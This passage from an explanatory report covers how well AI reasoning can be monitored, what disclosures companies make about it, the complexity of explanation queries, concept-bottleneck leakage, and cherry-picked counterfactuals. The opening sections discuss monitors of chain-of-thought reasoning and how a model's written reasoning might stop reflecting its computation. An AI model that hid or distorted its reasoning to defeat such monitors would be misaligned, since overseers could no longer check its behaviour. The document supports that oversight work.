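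The third request is that each company publish a policy stating which architectures it thinks could reduce monitorability, what evidence would persuade it that a suspect design was harmless, and how it would weigh performance against monitorability. Each company would also disclose roughly how much it was investing in such designs, for example as a share of its research computing and staff. Redwood accepts that companies would have to reveal some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest justifies it.

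### What companies disclose now

Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest checked what the leading companies already publish. They presented *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* in July 2026 at a workshop of ICML, a major machine-learning conference. They asked developers to give outsiders access to the chain of thought and to report four indicators:

- Naturalness is how easily a person can follow the reasoning text.
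- Faithfulness is how well the text reflects the computation that the model performed.
- Detection is how much harmful behaviour the monitoring system catches.
- Uplift is how much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning as well as the model's actions.

If a monitor caught 60% of harmful acts from the actions alone and 85% when it also saw the reasoning, the uplift would be 25 percentage points. An uplift near zero would mean either that the reasoning had become uninformative or that monitoring actions alone had become good enough.

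In an updated version, published in November under the same title, Davies and Bearman (2026) also ask for details of the architecture, which qualified outsiders could check. A model may still write out its reasoning when it no longer needs to, so access to the text alone could give false reassurance.

Both versions conclude that no company covers the full set but that at least one company has reported each indicator. The second finding is weaker than it sounds, because in the November audit Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all get full marks for uplift and only partial marks for everything else. A partial mark typically means that the company tested only one kind of task or used only one method, published the result in a research paper instead of the model's system card, or gave only summaries. For example, no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. The audit shows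 that companies can measure these indicators, but uplift is the only one it shows they can report fully.

The results are also hard to compare, because the companies define the indicators differently and rely mostly on private tests. Davies and Bearman regret this, but they deliberately avoid prescribing particular tests, partly so that developers can't tune their models to pass them. This choice makes comparison harder. They do suggest a common scale for naturalness and a shared set of threats for detection, and they recommend repeating the audit with more access than public documents provide.

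Redwood wants to know how architecture and training affect monitorability, and its reports would cover prototypes that a company might still abandon. Davies and Bearman instead concentrate on the results for each model, which they consider easier to verify and less commercially sensitive. Their indicators would fit into the system cards that companies already publish, much as the Frontier Model Forum recommended in January. But a system card usually appears when a model is ready for release, and by then the developer has already paid for the architecture.

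Disclosure could still change what companies do. A developer may be more willing to accept the burden of keeping its models monitorable if it can see that its competitors are doing the same, and a publicly reported decline in monitorability would damage its reputation. Davies and Bearman admit this may not be enough, since OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra and released the model anyway. They also describe a proposal by Shah and Dragan that would strengthen disclosure. Developers would commit to transparent architectures, or regulators might require them to, and any developer that moved away from written reasoning would have to show that its model was no harder to monitor.

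| Position | What is fixed | When | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture commitment | Which designs the developer will not build | Before training | People who can inspect the design or question the staff | The developer has broken its promise and should return to a permitted design |
| Outcome test | What the model must not be able to do unnoticed | After training, before internal use | The developer, unless an agreement or law brings in outsiders | The model stays unused until monitoring improves or the developer undoes the change |
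| Disclosure | What the developer must report | At regular intervals or with each new model | Outside reviewers, as far as their access allows | Nothing automatic, though critics, competitors and governments can respond |

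## Which classes of model can answer which questions efficiently

A system's design matters to auditors because effort alone will not always get the answer they need out of a model. Computer scientists have worked out how much effort different kinds of model can require, and for some questions the differences are enormous. This work began with logical rules rather than machine learning.

*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares more than a dozen ways of writing the same rule by how compact each form is and which queries a computer can answer from it in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the rule's size, so doubling the size might multiply the work by four or eight. Exponential work grows much faster and can double with every extra input.

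### Compact rules and easy questions

Suppose a lender wants to confirm 20 facts about each applicant and accepts either of two documents for each fact, such as a passport or a driving licence for identity. The rule takes 20 lines to write as a list of requirements, but 2²⁰ lines, or 1,048,576, as a list of every acceptable combination of documents. Darwiche and Marquis use a rule with this structure to prove that the first form can be exponentially smaller than the second.

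A list of the combinations a rule accepts is longer than a list of its requirements, but it makes some questions easier to answer. To find out whether any applicant could satisfy the rule, a computer only has to check that the list of combinations isn't empty. No known method always answers that question quickly from a list of requirements, which can conflict with one another in complicated ways. But a list of requirements makes it easy to tell whether the rule accepts everybody, which is hard to tell from a list of combinations.

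A table of every approved case, with every input filled in, makes all eight of the paper's queries easy to answer, but it is often far too big to use. A decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, can be a good compromise. For a rule that approves anyone with an odd number of "yes" answers, the diagram grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the list of requirements and the list of combinations both grow exponentially.

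Darwiche and Marquis advise designers to decide first which operations their application needs, then to choose the most compact form that supports them in polynomial time. Rudin and others recommend the same order for AI systems. A developer who builds freely can't always translate the result into a convenient form later. According to a classical result that Darwiche and Marquis cite, no method can translate every rule into a reasonably small form from which a computer can quickly tell what the rule implies, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

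A form that a computer can query easily may still be unreadable for people. Darwiche and Marquis note that the most powerful forms on their map are unsuitable for people to write or interpret directly.

### Three queries about one decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied this approach to models that take yes-or-no inputs and return a yes-or-no verdict. They studied three main queries:

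- Minimum change required: would changing at most *k* inputs reverse the verdict?
- Minimum sufficient reason: do some *k* or fewer of the inputs guarantee the verdict, whatever values the others take?
- Count completions: if some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a "yes"?

The first query is the refused applicant's counterfactual question. The second is a strict kind of attribution question, and the third gives the probability of approval when only part of an application is known. Barceló and colleagues also considered an easier version of the second query, in which the computer only checks whether a proposed set of inputs is sufficient.

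The comparison covers three classes of model. Free binary decision diagrams, which include decision trees, are flowcharts in which no path tests the same input twice. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and outputs "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. A multilayer perceptron is a basic neural network.

| Query | Free binary decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
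| Minimum change required | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly verify a "yes" answer given the right evidence, but no known method always finds that evidence quickly. For a coNP-complete problem, the same is true of a "no" answer. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder, because even checking a proposed solution can be hard. Researchers believe #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still. These differences all depend on unproved conjectures, such as P ≠ NP.

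No class is best on every query. Perceptrons are better than decision diagrams for finding the smallest sufficient reason, and decision diagrams are better for counting. Neural networks are never better than either, though they tie with perceptrons on counting, partly because the categories are broad. A computer can count a perceptron's completions quickly if the weights are small whole numbers, and can always approximate the count efficiently, but neither is true of neural networks in general.

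Finding the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the shortest one that guarantees the verdict, is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people often cite as examples of readable systems. A judge can follow one path through a tree and still have no quick way to find that reason. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) finds that explaining models designed to be interpretable can take exponential time, although some hard cases become manageable when certain features of the problem stay small. *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a language for explanation queries, shows that computing an answer can be much harder than checking one, even for a decision tree.

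Barceló and colleagues don't claim that complexity is the right definition of interpretability. Most other definitions relate interpretability to human understanding. Their queries cover only how a verdict depends on the inputs, not which training data led to it or what a model is planning while it runs.

### A scoring rule with three inputs

Suppose a lender approves a loan if 3*a* + 2*b* + 2*c* is at least 5. Here *a* is 1 if the applicant has lived at her address for three years, *b* is 1 if she earns more than £35,000, *c* is 1 if she has no other debts, and each is 0 otherwise. An applicant with the values (1, 0, 0) scores 3, so the lender refuses her.

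This rule is a perceptron. To find the smallest change, a computer ranks the inputs by how far changing each one would move the score towards the threshold, then changes them in that order until the decision flips. Changing *a* would lower her score by 3, while changing *b* or *c* would raise it by 2. Changing *b* alone raises her score to 5, and the lender approves.

The smallest sufficient reason for her refusal is that *b* and *c* are both 0, which keeps her score at 3 or below wherever she lives. No single input is enough, because fixing one leaves *b* or *c* free to change, and changing either could bring her score to 5. As for counting, three of the four applicants with *a* = 1 would get a loan, and none with *a* = 0 would.

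The same rule can be written as a short decision diagram. The first question is about the address, and anyone with *a* = 0 is refused. Of the rest, anyone with a high enough income is approved, and the others get a question about their debts. To find the fewest answers an applicant would have to change to reverse the verdict, a computer works backwards from the verdicts and records, at each question, the fewest changes needed from there. With only eight possible applicants, though, it could try them all, whatever the form of the model.

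Now suppose the lender uses a neural network with 30 yes-or-no inputs. There are 2³⁰ possible applicants, or about a billion. A computer that ran the network a million times a second could try them all in about 18 minutes, but with 60 inputs it would need more than 36,000 years.

Some questions about the 30-input network can still be answered quickly. There are only 4,525 ways to change one, two or three inputs, so if a change that small would reverse the refusal, the computer can find it in a fraction of a second without looking inside the network. Finding a sufficient reason takes more work. There are 142,506 sets of five inputs, and to confirm by brute force that one of them guarantees the refusal, the computer has to try all 33.5 million settings of the other 25. To find a sufficient reason for a perceptron with 30 inputs, the computer would only have to sort 30 numbers and do some addition.

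These hardness results describe the worst case in a class of models. A particular network might compute exactly the three-input rule above, and an auditor who discovered this could answer every query easily. But a developer who chooses a neural network has no general guarantee that this will happen.

### Small changes in design

Later theorems show that quite small design choices can determine whether a question is easy or hard to answer. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, which combine the verdicts of several models. Finding the smallest change that alters the verdict is easy for one linear model, such as a perceptron, but NP-complete for an ensemble of just two. For ensembles with a fixed number of decision trees, most of the queries take polynomial time, although the work can grow as *m*ᵏ for *k* trees with *m* end points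 each. With 100 end points per tree, three trees give a million combinations and ten give 10²⁰. The paper therefore recommends a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

Some neural networks also allow efficient answers, including neural additive models, which use a separate small network for each input and add up the outputs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a verdict while the other inputs stay within a chosen range. The algorithm first works out how far each input could move the score towards the opposite verdict. It then lets inputs vary, starting with those that could move the score least, for as long as their combined effect can't reverse the verdict.

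Suppose an approved applicant is 5 points above the threshold, and four inputs could lower her score by 1, 2, 3 and 6 points. The first two can both vary without changing the approval, because together they lower her score by at most 3 points. If the third varied too, she could lose 6 points, so the smallest sufficient reason consists of the last two inputs. The inputs to an ordinary network can't be ranked this way, because the effect of one can depend on the others. The additive design avoids this problem by excluding interactions, so it can't learn, for example, that debt matters more when income is low.

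Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, tried to relax that restriction. They proved that the problem becomes as hard as for general networks even if each interaction involves only a small, fixed number of inputs. They also found that it becomes manageable again if the interactions are sparse and overlap little, or if a sufficient reason is defined more strictly, so that each part of the model may assume a different value for the same free input. The stricter definition can make an explanation longer than necessary, but the explanation still guarantees the verdict. On nine benchmarks, their models were much more accurate than plain additive ones, and the explanations were smaller than those from standard algorithms.

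These results are the best theoretical support for choosing the audit questions before the architecture. The developer must accept the restriction on interactions before training, but in return gets a guarantee, which no known method can efficiently provide for every ordinary network. So far, the guarantee covers only models with a fixed list of inputs, which are very different from language models that read free text.

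### Approximate answers and overall patterns

Finding a counterfactual can be hard even if an auditor only needs one that is close to the best. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) scores each proposed change by its cost plus the remaining distance between the model's output and the target. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a score within even an exponentially large factor of the best possible one. This holds for simple neural networks with one hidden layer, and for some tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models.

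These results may matter less for real models, because the proofs work by building a difficult logic puzzle into a model, and a model trained on loan applications may contain no such puzzle. The theorems also assume yes-or-no inputs and leave continuous ones, such as exact income, largely unexplored. Artelt and colleagues acknowledge that the rough methods people use in practice often find helpful counterfactuals, and they call for more work on average cases. Rerunning the model will still show an applicant whether a suggested change works, but not whether there is an easier one. Artelt and colleagues conclude that some classes of model may be unsuitable where people need the best answer.

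Questions about a model's overall behaviour can be easier to answer than questions about one decision. Suppose a regulator wants a set of inputs that largely settles the lender's verdicts, so that two past applicants who match on those inputs get the same verdict at least 95% of the time on average. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) presents a method that finds such a set in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network, if the question is about a fixed dataset. The method starts with all the inputs and removes them one by one until removing any other would bring the rate of agreement below 95%.

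The method works because adding an input to the set never lowers the average agreement, though it can lower the agreement for a single applicant. Suppose most people with her income were refused, as she was, but most people with both her income and her postcode were approved. Adding her postcode makes her refusal look less predictable, so removing inputs one at a time can end at a set larger than necessary. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that the single-decision version remains NP-hard for neural networks, even on a fixed dataset.

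This supports the case for testing the finished model, because many of a regulator's questions are about patterns across many decisions. It is less helpful to a refused applicant who wants to know about her own case. The regulator's answer covers only the applicants in the dataset. The method finds a set from which nothing more can be removed, but a smaller set may exist.

### Questions about the world

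Even an exact answer about a model can be bad advice. In the scoring example, the applicant needs only to earn more than £35,000. But if the better-paid job is in another city, she will have to move, and *a* will fall to 0. Her new score will be 2, lower than before. The counterfactual was correct about the model, which would approve her if her income rose and her address history stayed the same, but taking the job would change both.

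Looking only at the model can also overstate how much an applicant must change. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender's model adds the salary to five times the bank balance and requires a total of $225,000, so the applicant's total is $25,000 short. Judged by the model alone, the applicant needs a $25,000 raise or another $5,000 in the bank. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to the balance and brings the total to $225,000.

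Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing only the inputs named in a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the predicted result only if those inputs don't affect any others. Otherwise, good advice requires a causal model of how the applicant's circumstances influence one another. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) points out that people rarely have a complete causal model, and that a wrong one can lead to advice that doesn't work. Artelt and colleagues found no results on how hard it is to compute counterfactuals that take causes into account, and they call this gap alarming because lenders and others already use counterfactuals to advise people. A simpler architecture would make it easier to find out how the lender's model would treat a different application, but the lender would still need evidence from outside the model about how changing jobs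 affects people's savings, debts and addresses.

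## Counterfactual questions in concept-based, modular and symbolic systems

A lender that can reproduce its model's decisions can rerun the model on an edited application, whatever the architecture. But suppose the model inferred from an applicant's covering letter that her income was unstable. She may want to know whether it would have approved the loan if it had inferred that her income was stable. The application has no field for that inference, and in an ordinary network nobody knows in advance which activations to change. The lender could rewrite the letter, but a new letter might also change what the model infers about her job or debts.

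Some architectures store such a judgement in its own labelled location, where an overseer can read and overwrite it. The answer she gets to a counterfactual question is reliable only to the extent that the label matches what the model has learned to store there.

### Correcting one concept

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named, human-readable concepts inside a model. One part of the model scores the input on each concept, and a second part computes the output from those scores alone. The training examples therefore need labels for both the concepts and the final answer.

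Suppose the first part of the lender's model reads an application and gives three scores between 0 and 1: 0.2 for stable income, 0.9 for manageable debts and 0.8 for good repayment history. The second part multiplies these by 5, 3 and 2, adds them up and approves the loan if the total is at least 7. The applicant's total is 1.0 + 2.7 + 1.6 = 5.3, so the model refuses her. If a loan officer who has seen her payslips changes the income score to 1, the total rises to 9.3 and the model approves the loan. The officer can also work out that an income score of 0.54 or more would have been enough.

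Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of correction in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, on knee x-rays and photographs of birds. They wanted to be able to ask, for example, whether a model would still predict severe arthritis if it had not detected a bone spur in the x-ray. Their models were about as accurate as ordinary models. When the researchers replaced mistaken concept scores with the correct values, as an expert might, the final predictions improved substantially. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade by roughly a quarter.

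These experiments showed that the second part of the model used correct concepts well, but not that each score contained only the information its label described.

### Leakage and side channels

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) found that concept scores can carry information about the input beyond the concepts they represent. This is called leakage, and the obvious remedies did not fully remove it.

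Leakage is possible because a score can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose the lender's model learns to give people in steady jobs a stability score of 0.8 if they belong to one religion and 0.9 if they belong to another. Both scores look like "stable income" to the loan officer. The score has a weight of 5, so the gap is worth half a point, which can decide a close case. When she overwrites 0.8 with 1, she removes both the religious signal and the model's uncertainty about the applicant's income. If the verdict changes, she can't tell which of the two caused the change.

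*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a score labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. An overseer could predict exactly how the output would change if she altered the score, but she would be wrong to describe that change as the effect of the concept of sports.

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) traced leakage partly to incomplete lists of concepts. If the lender's list omits a recent bankruptcy, training rewards the model for encoding it in one of the other scores. One remedy is to add a side channel for unlabelled information. This can restore accuracy because a strict bottleneck often discards useful information that isn't on the list, as Gao and colleagues explain.

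The side channel also makes the model less likely to misuse its labelled scores, but it weakens the guarantee. Suppose the side channel subtracts 3 points from the applicant's total. Correcting her stability score then raises the total only from 2.3 to 6.3, and the model still refuses the loan. The loan officer learns that a stable income would not have been enough, but the 3 points subtracted by the side channel have no label. This answer also assumes that the side channel's output would stay the same. If the applicant really had a stable income, her letter would probably read differently, which could change that output because the side channel also takes the letter as input.

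CB-LLM, a family of concept-based language models, uses adversarial training to keep the named concepts out of the side channel. Typically, a second network learns to recover the concepts from the channel while the main model learns to prevent it. If this works, overwriting the stability score won't leave a copy of the old judgement in the side channel. But the method removes only listed concepts, so it wouldn't keep religion out unless the lender had listed it.

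### Concept-based language models

*Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024) describes an early version of CB-LLM that classifies text. Each training example is first scored on every concept. A new layer on top of an existing language model learns to match those scores, and a final linear step learns to predict the category from a small number of them. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) extends the design to models that write text, and reports that the design classifies as accurately as an ordinary model.

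A classifier needs only the concepts that matter for its categories. A model that writes about anything needs a much longer list, which will still leave something out. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs, therefore divides its internal state into three parts just before it chooses its words. Guide Labs reports in *Steerling-8B* (2026) that the first part represents about 33,000 known concepts, which are labelled in the training data. The second represents about 100,000 unlabelled concepts that the model discovers during training, and the third is a residual that contains everything else.

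The last step is linear, so the score for each possible word is a simple sum:

word score = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

An overseer can see how much the concept "formal tone" added to a particular word's score and calculate exactly what the score would have been without it. This covers only the last step, because the layers that determine how formal the text should be are still an ordinary neural network. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

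The residual is whatever the first two parts leave over, so the three parts always add up to the original internal state. In ordinary use, the concept layer therefore sorts the information that reaches the output without limiting it. An overseer who edits a concept also has to hold the residual fixed, because recalculating it would cancel the edit.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier, stricter design in which only known and discovered concepts reach the output. Madsen and colleagues later compared models with and without the residual in small-scale trials, and kept the residual because the models without it were noticeably less capable. Guide Labs also reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. That is encouraging, but a small effect on average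 scores doesn't show that the residual was unimportant to a particular answer.

Madsen and colleagues measured the model after each of three stages of training:

| Measure | After pre-training | After mid-training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of word scores from known and discovered concepts | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Overlap between known and discovered concepts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
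| Match between a concept's label and the words it promotes (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The share in the first row includes discovered concepts, which have no labels in the training data, and it sums the absolute values of the contributions. Suppose known concepts add 6 to a word's score, discovered concepts subtract 3 and the residual adds 1. Concepts then account for 9 of the 10 points in the absolute total, but the residual supplies a quarter of the final score of 4. If the next-best word scores 3.5 with no contribution from its own residual, removing the residual changes which word the model writes.

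The overlap between known and discovered concepts nearly doubled during instruction training, when the model learned to follow requests. Madsen and colleagues offer only a hypothesis about the cause. More overlap makes counterfactual answers less reliable, because an overseer who suppresses a known concept may leave much of the same information in a discovered one.

None of these measures directly tests whether a known concept carries information that its label omits. As one precaution against this kind of leakage, the researchers replaced the model's own concept scores with the correct labels during training. They did this every time at first, then half the time, and had stopped by the end of mid-training. The model has to work without the labels in real use, but once the replacement stopped, training could again reward it for putting extra information into its scores.

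Overwriting a concept doesn't always work either. After pre-training, Madsen and colleagues tried to push the model towards 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding each concept's own direction to the internal state. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the push. An overseer who saw no change might have concluded that these concepts made no difference to the output, when the model had never learned to respond to such edits. Madsen and colleagues then added four short phases of training that rewarded the model for activating an injected concept and using words that express it. By the end of mid-training, the average score for expressing the target concept had risen from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and text quality had also risen slightly.

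A model that responds well to such edits may not use the concept in the same way when nobody intervenes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that successful steering identifies a way to control a model but does not show that the model's own computation depends on the concept. The direction that produces the change may mix several concepts or rely on a shortcut. The evidence would be stronger if the same edit worked in different settings and had only the expected effects.

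Concept scores can still help outside researchers decide where to look. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) examines what happens inside Steerling-8B when examples in the prompt make it sound more overconfident. Even with medical examples, the biggest changes were mostly in concepts related to procedures and general reasoning, not medicine. This shows which concepts changed along with the behaviour, but to find out whether any of them caused it, researchers would have to suppress those concepts and see whether the overconfidence disappeared.

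Steerling's known concepts include demographic ones, so a lender's regulator could suppress a concept related to religion and rerun a loan decision. If the decision changed, the regulator would have good reason to investigate. If it didn't, religion might still have influenced the decision through a discovered concept, the residual, or a concept whose label seems unrelated to religion.

### Readable interfaces between modules

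Developers can also divide a system into modules that exchange readable messages. One module might extract facts from a loan application and pass them to another that assesses whether the applicant can afford the loan. A loan officer could change "two dependants" to "none" in the message and rerun only the second module. She would learn how the change affected that module's judgement, but not how the module reached it or why the first module reported two dependants. A free-text message can also carry information beyond its plain meaning, as a concept score can.

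A design that prevents information from passing at all can give a firmer guarantee. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers fixed types of question about a document. A public legal office could ask it which department should handle a court letter, how urgent the letter is and whether it imposes a fine. The model processes these questions together, but its attention mechanism lets each question draw only on the letter and that question's own text. Asking about the fine therefore can't change the answer about urgency. Tests on a trained model confirmed this to within rounding error.

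The separation matters because, as Antunes and colleagues argue, an auditor can't check answers one by one if each depends on what else was asked. If urgency ought to depend on the fine, the office can include the answer about the fine in the request about urgency, where an auditor can see it and change it. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited seven other models of this type and found that on some, asking several questions in one request could change the answers without any indication.

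Training can't undo this guarantee, because no path connects one question to another. Concept scores don't have the same protection. A path does exist there, and the label records only what the developers intended it to carry, so training can change what a score means. However, separating the questions doesn't explain any of the answers. A trained network of about 110 million parameters still processes the letter, and the same misleading phrase could affect every answer.

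*A Structural Dynamics Graph World Model* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose modules are readable, as well as the connections between them. The model predicts how a physical system, such as a network of rivers, will change. For each part of the system, it combines the part's own behaviour, the effects of its neighbours and an optional learned correction. People write the first two as rules or equations, and the model records what each of the three contributed at every step.

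This record helps the researchers find faults by testing one repair at a time. Suppose the model predicts a flood too early. They can correct the assumed travel time between two river gauges and rerun the prediction, then restore the old value and try a different repair. The most likely fault is the one whose repair reduces the error most. Each trial answers the counterfactual question of how accurate the prediction would have been if one internal part had been right.

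Wang and colleagues introduced six kinds of fault, including missing connections and wrong delays. Trial repair ranked the true fault first every time. Ranking candidates by the size of the nearby prediction error did so a third of the time, and random ranking did so 10% of the time. The perfect score may not hold for real faults, because the test faults were artificial and the right repair was always among the candidates. The right repair for a real fault may be one nobody has thought to try. The method also requires people to state how each part works, so it can't be used on an ordinary neural network.

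The learned correction can still hide a mistake. In another test, the researchers deliberately gave the model a spring that was 25% too weak, and the correction roughly halved the prediction error. An overseer could see from the record that the correction was large, but not that it was making up for a faulty spring. Wang and colleagues advise checking the stated rules whenever the correction keeps pushing in the same direction or reaches its limit.

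### Neural proposals and symbolic checks

A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network with explicit rules or logic. Often the neural part proposes an output and the symbolic part checks it or reasons from it. Wang and colleagues' model does a simple version of this when it uses the learned correction. After combining its three influences, the model moves the prediction to the nearest state that obeys the stated constraints.

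Suppose two connected tanks hold 10 litres between them, and the model predicts 7 litres in one and 5 in the other. The final step subtracts a litre from each, which gives 6 and 4. The total is now correct, but the tanks might really hold 3 and 7. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this step reduced the worst violation of the constraints from 8 units to practically zero, but they stress that satisfying the constraints doesn't necessarily make the predictions accurate.

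In other systems, the symbolic part does most of the reasoning. *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations* (Trinh et al., 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, which proves geometry theorems. A symbolic engine first derives everything it can from the given facts. If that doesn't prove the theorem, a language model suggests an extra point or line and the engine tries again. The system solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

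One of the paper's simpler examples is to prove that if sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC are equal, the angles at B and C are equal too. The language model adds a point D at the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching pairs of sides: AB and AC, BD and CD, and the shared side AD. The two triangles are therefore identical in shape and size, so the angles at B and C are equal.

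Anyone can check this proof, and an overseer can delete D and rerun the engine to see whether it still finds a proof. But the proof doesn't show why the language model suggested the midpoint. In geometry this hardly matters, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where the idea came from.

Suppose a lender's neural network reads an applicant's letter and reports "unstable income", and a rule engine refuses anyone with unstable income. The engine can prove that the refusal follows from the rule, and that the applicant would have passed this rule if the network had reported a stable income. It can't show that the report was true, or that the network didn't base it on a mention of her religion. The applicant can therefore get an exact answer about the rule, but the neural network made the judgement she would want to challenge.

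### Choosing which counterfactual to report

A lender can also mislead an applicant with a true counterfactual. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender who tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She would also have got it if she had identified as male. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change as few things as possible, but gives her the one with two changes to hide that gender affected the decision.

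Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best available one under the lender's real procedure. That procedure includes the model, the method of searching for alternatives and the rule for ranking them. But the lender can look at the results and then claim to have used a different rule.

In the worked example, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The model would approve a man of the same age with the same job and an income of €28,000, or a 31-year-old woman with a permanent job and an income of €26,000. The first alternative changes two features and the second changes three, so the first is better if the lender counts changes. If the lender instead puts all the features on a common scale and measures total distance, the second is slightly closer to the applicant, at 1.025 compared with 1.044. Both rules are standard,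 and choosing the distance rule lets the lender give an explanation that leaves out gender.

To see whether an auditor could detect this, Hinns and colleagues ran experiments on Adult, a widely used dataset about people's incomes. They simulated a provider who secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex or marital and family status. When the provider claimed to rank explanations by distance, an auditor who reran the full procedure on ten cases could see that some of the reported explanations weren't the best by that measure. When the provider claimed to rank them by number of changes instead, the same ten cases showed no discrepancies. The auditor found eight discrepancies only after checking 100 cases.

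An auditor without the full procedure has even less chance of detecting cherry-picked explanations. Search methods usually try only some of the possible changes, and the ones they find depend on the random seed, the number that starts the random choices. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs. Each pair had one run with all features open to change and one with the sensitive features excluded. In 25 pairs, the restricted search found explanations with fewer changes on average, so an auditor can't assume that cherry-picked explanations will look worse than honest ones.

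A simple architecture makes some deception easier to catch. Suppose a lender says it uses a linear model, such as a perceptron, but tells men that they would be approved if they earned more than €50,000 and women that they would be approved if they earned less. No linear model with only income and gender as inputs can behave like this, because extra income has to push everyone's score in the same direction. The auditor would know that the lender had misdescribed its model or its method. If the lender had said it used a large neural network, the same explanations would not expose the deception, because such a network could behave this way.

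Because detection is so unreliable, Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the procedure in advance. For a loan decision, the specification would have to name the exact model and search method, the features the search may change, and every random seed. It would also have to set the ranking rule, the tie-breaking rule and the length of the search, preferably as a number of attempts, because a time limit gives different results on faster computers. An auditor could then rerun the search and check that the applicant received the top-ranked explanation. But a lender that writes its own specification can privately try several and publish the most flattering one, so Hinns and colleagues want regulators to set common standards for fields such as banking.

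## Attribution questions and the separation of training data

To find out which past loans led the lender's model to refuse an application, the risk officer would have to change the training data rather than edit the application and rerun the model. But nobody can simply remove one loan's influence from an ordinary trained model.

### Shared weights and influence functions

Each training example adjusts weights that earlier examples have already changed. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and each past loan moves it halfway towards that loan's target. Loan A has a target of 1 and moves the weight to 0.5. Loan B has a target of 0 and moves it back to 0.25. A lender that had logged both moves might try to remove loan A by subtracting 0.5, which would leave −0.25. But training on loan B alone would have left the weight at 0, because loan B lowered the weight only after loan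 A had raised it. A large model has billions of weights. Training also usually takes examples in a random order, so two runs on identical data can produce different weights.

The best-known way to estimate an answer after training is a technique from statistics called influence functions. It estimates how an output would change if developers retrained the model without one example:

influence = the example's push on the weights × a curvature correction × the output's sensitivity to the weights

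A training example scores highly if it pushed the weights in a direction that makes the output more likely. The score needs a correction because the rest of the data constrains some weights more than others. The exact correction takes too much computation for a large language model, so researchers approximate it. The method also assumes that training continued until no small change to the weights would help, but developers usually stop before then.

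In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of the technique on language models. They trained one model on a full set of texts and another on the same texts without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or supported certain facts. They looked only at questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, because the missing sentences had evidently mattered there. For each question, they counted how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores were among those removed.

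The results depended on the subject. The best version reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" but only 30% for words such as "himself", where an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, the best result was 35% on one collection of texts and 26% on Wikipedia. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still related to the question. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for example, they often mentioned only Paris or only France. These were small models, each trained once, so the figures may differ for larger ones.

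Some outputs may not trace back to a short list of sources. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its training data supported. After Sindlinger and colleagues removed the supporting sentences they could identify and retrained the model, it still learned about 400 of those facts.

Attribution methods can disagree, so someone acting in bad faith could pick the one that supports their claim, according to *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026). Influence scores can help the risk officer choose which past loans to examine, but they can't establish that those loans led to the refusal.

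### SISA: one model for each part of the data

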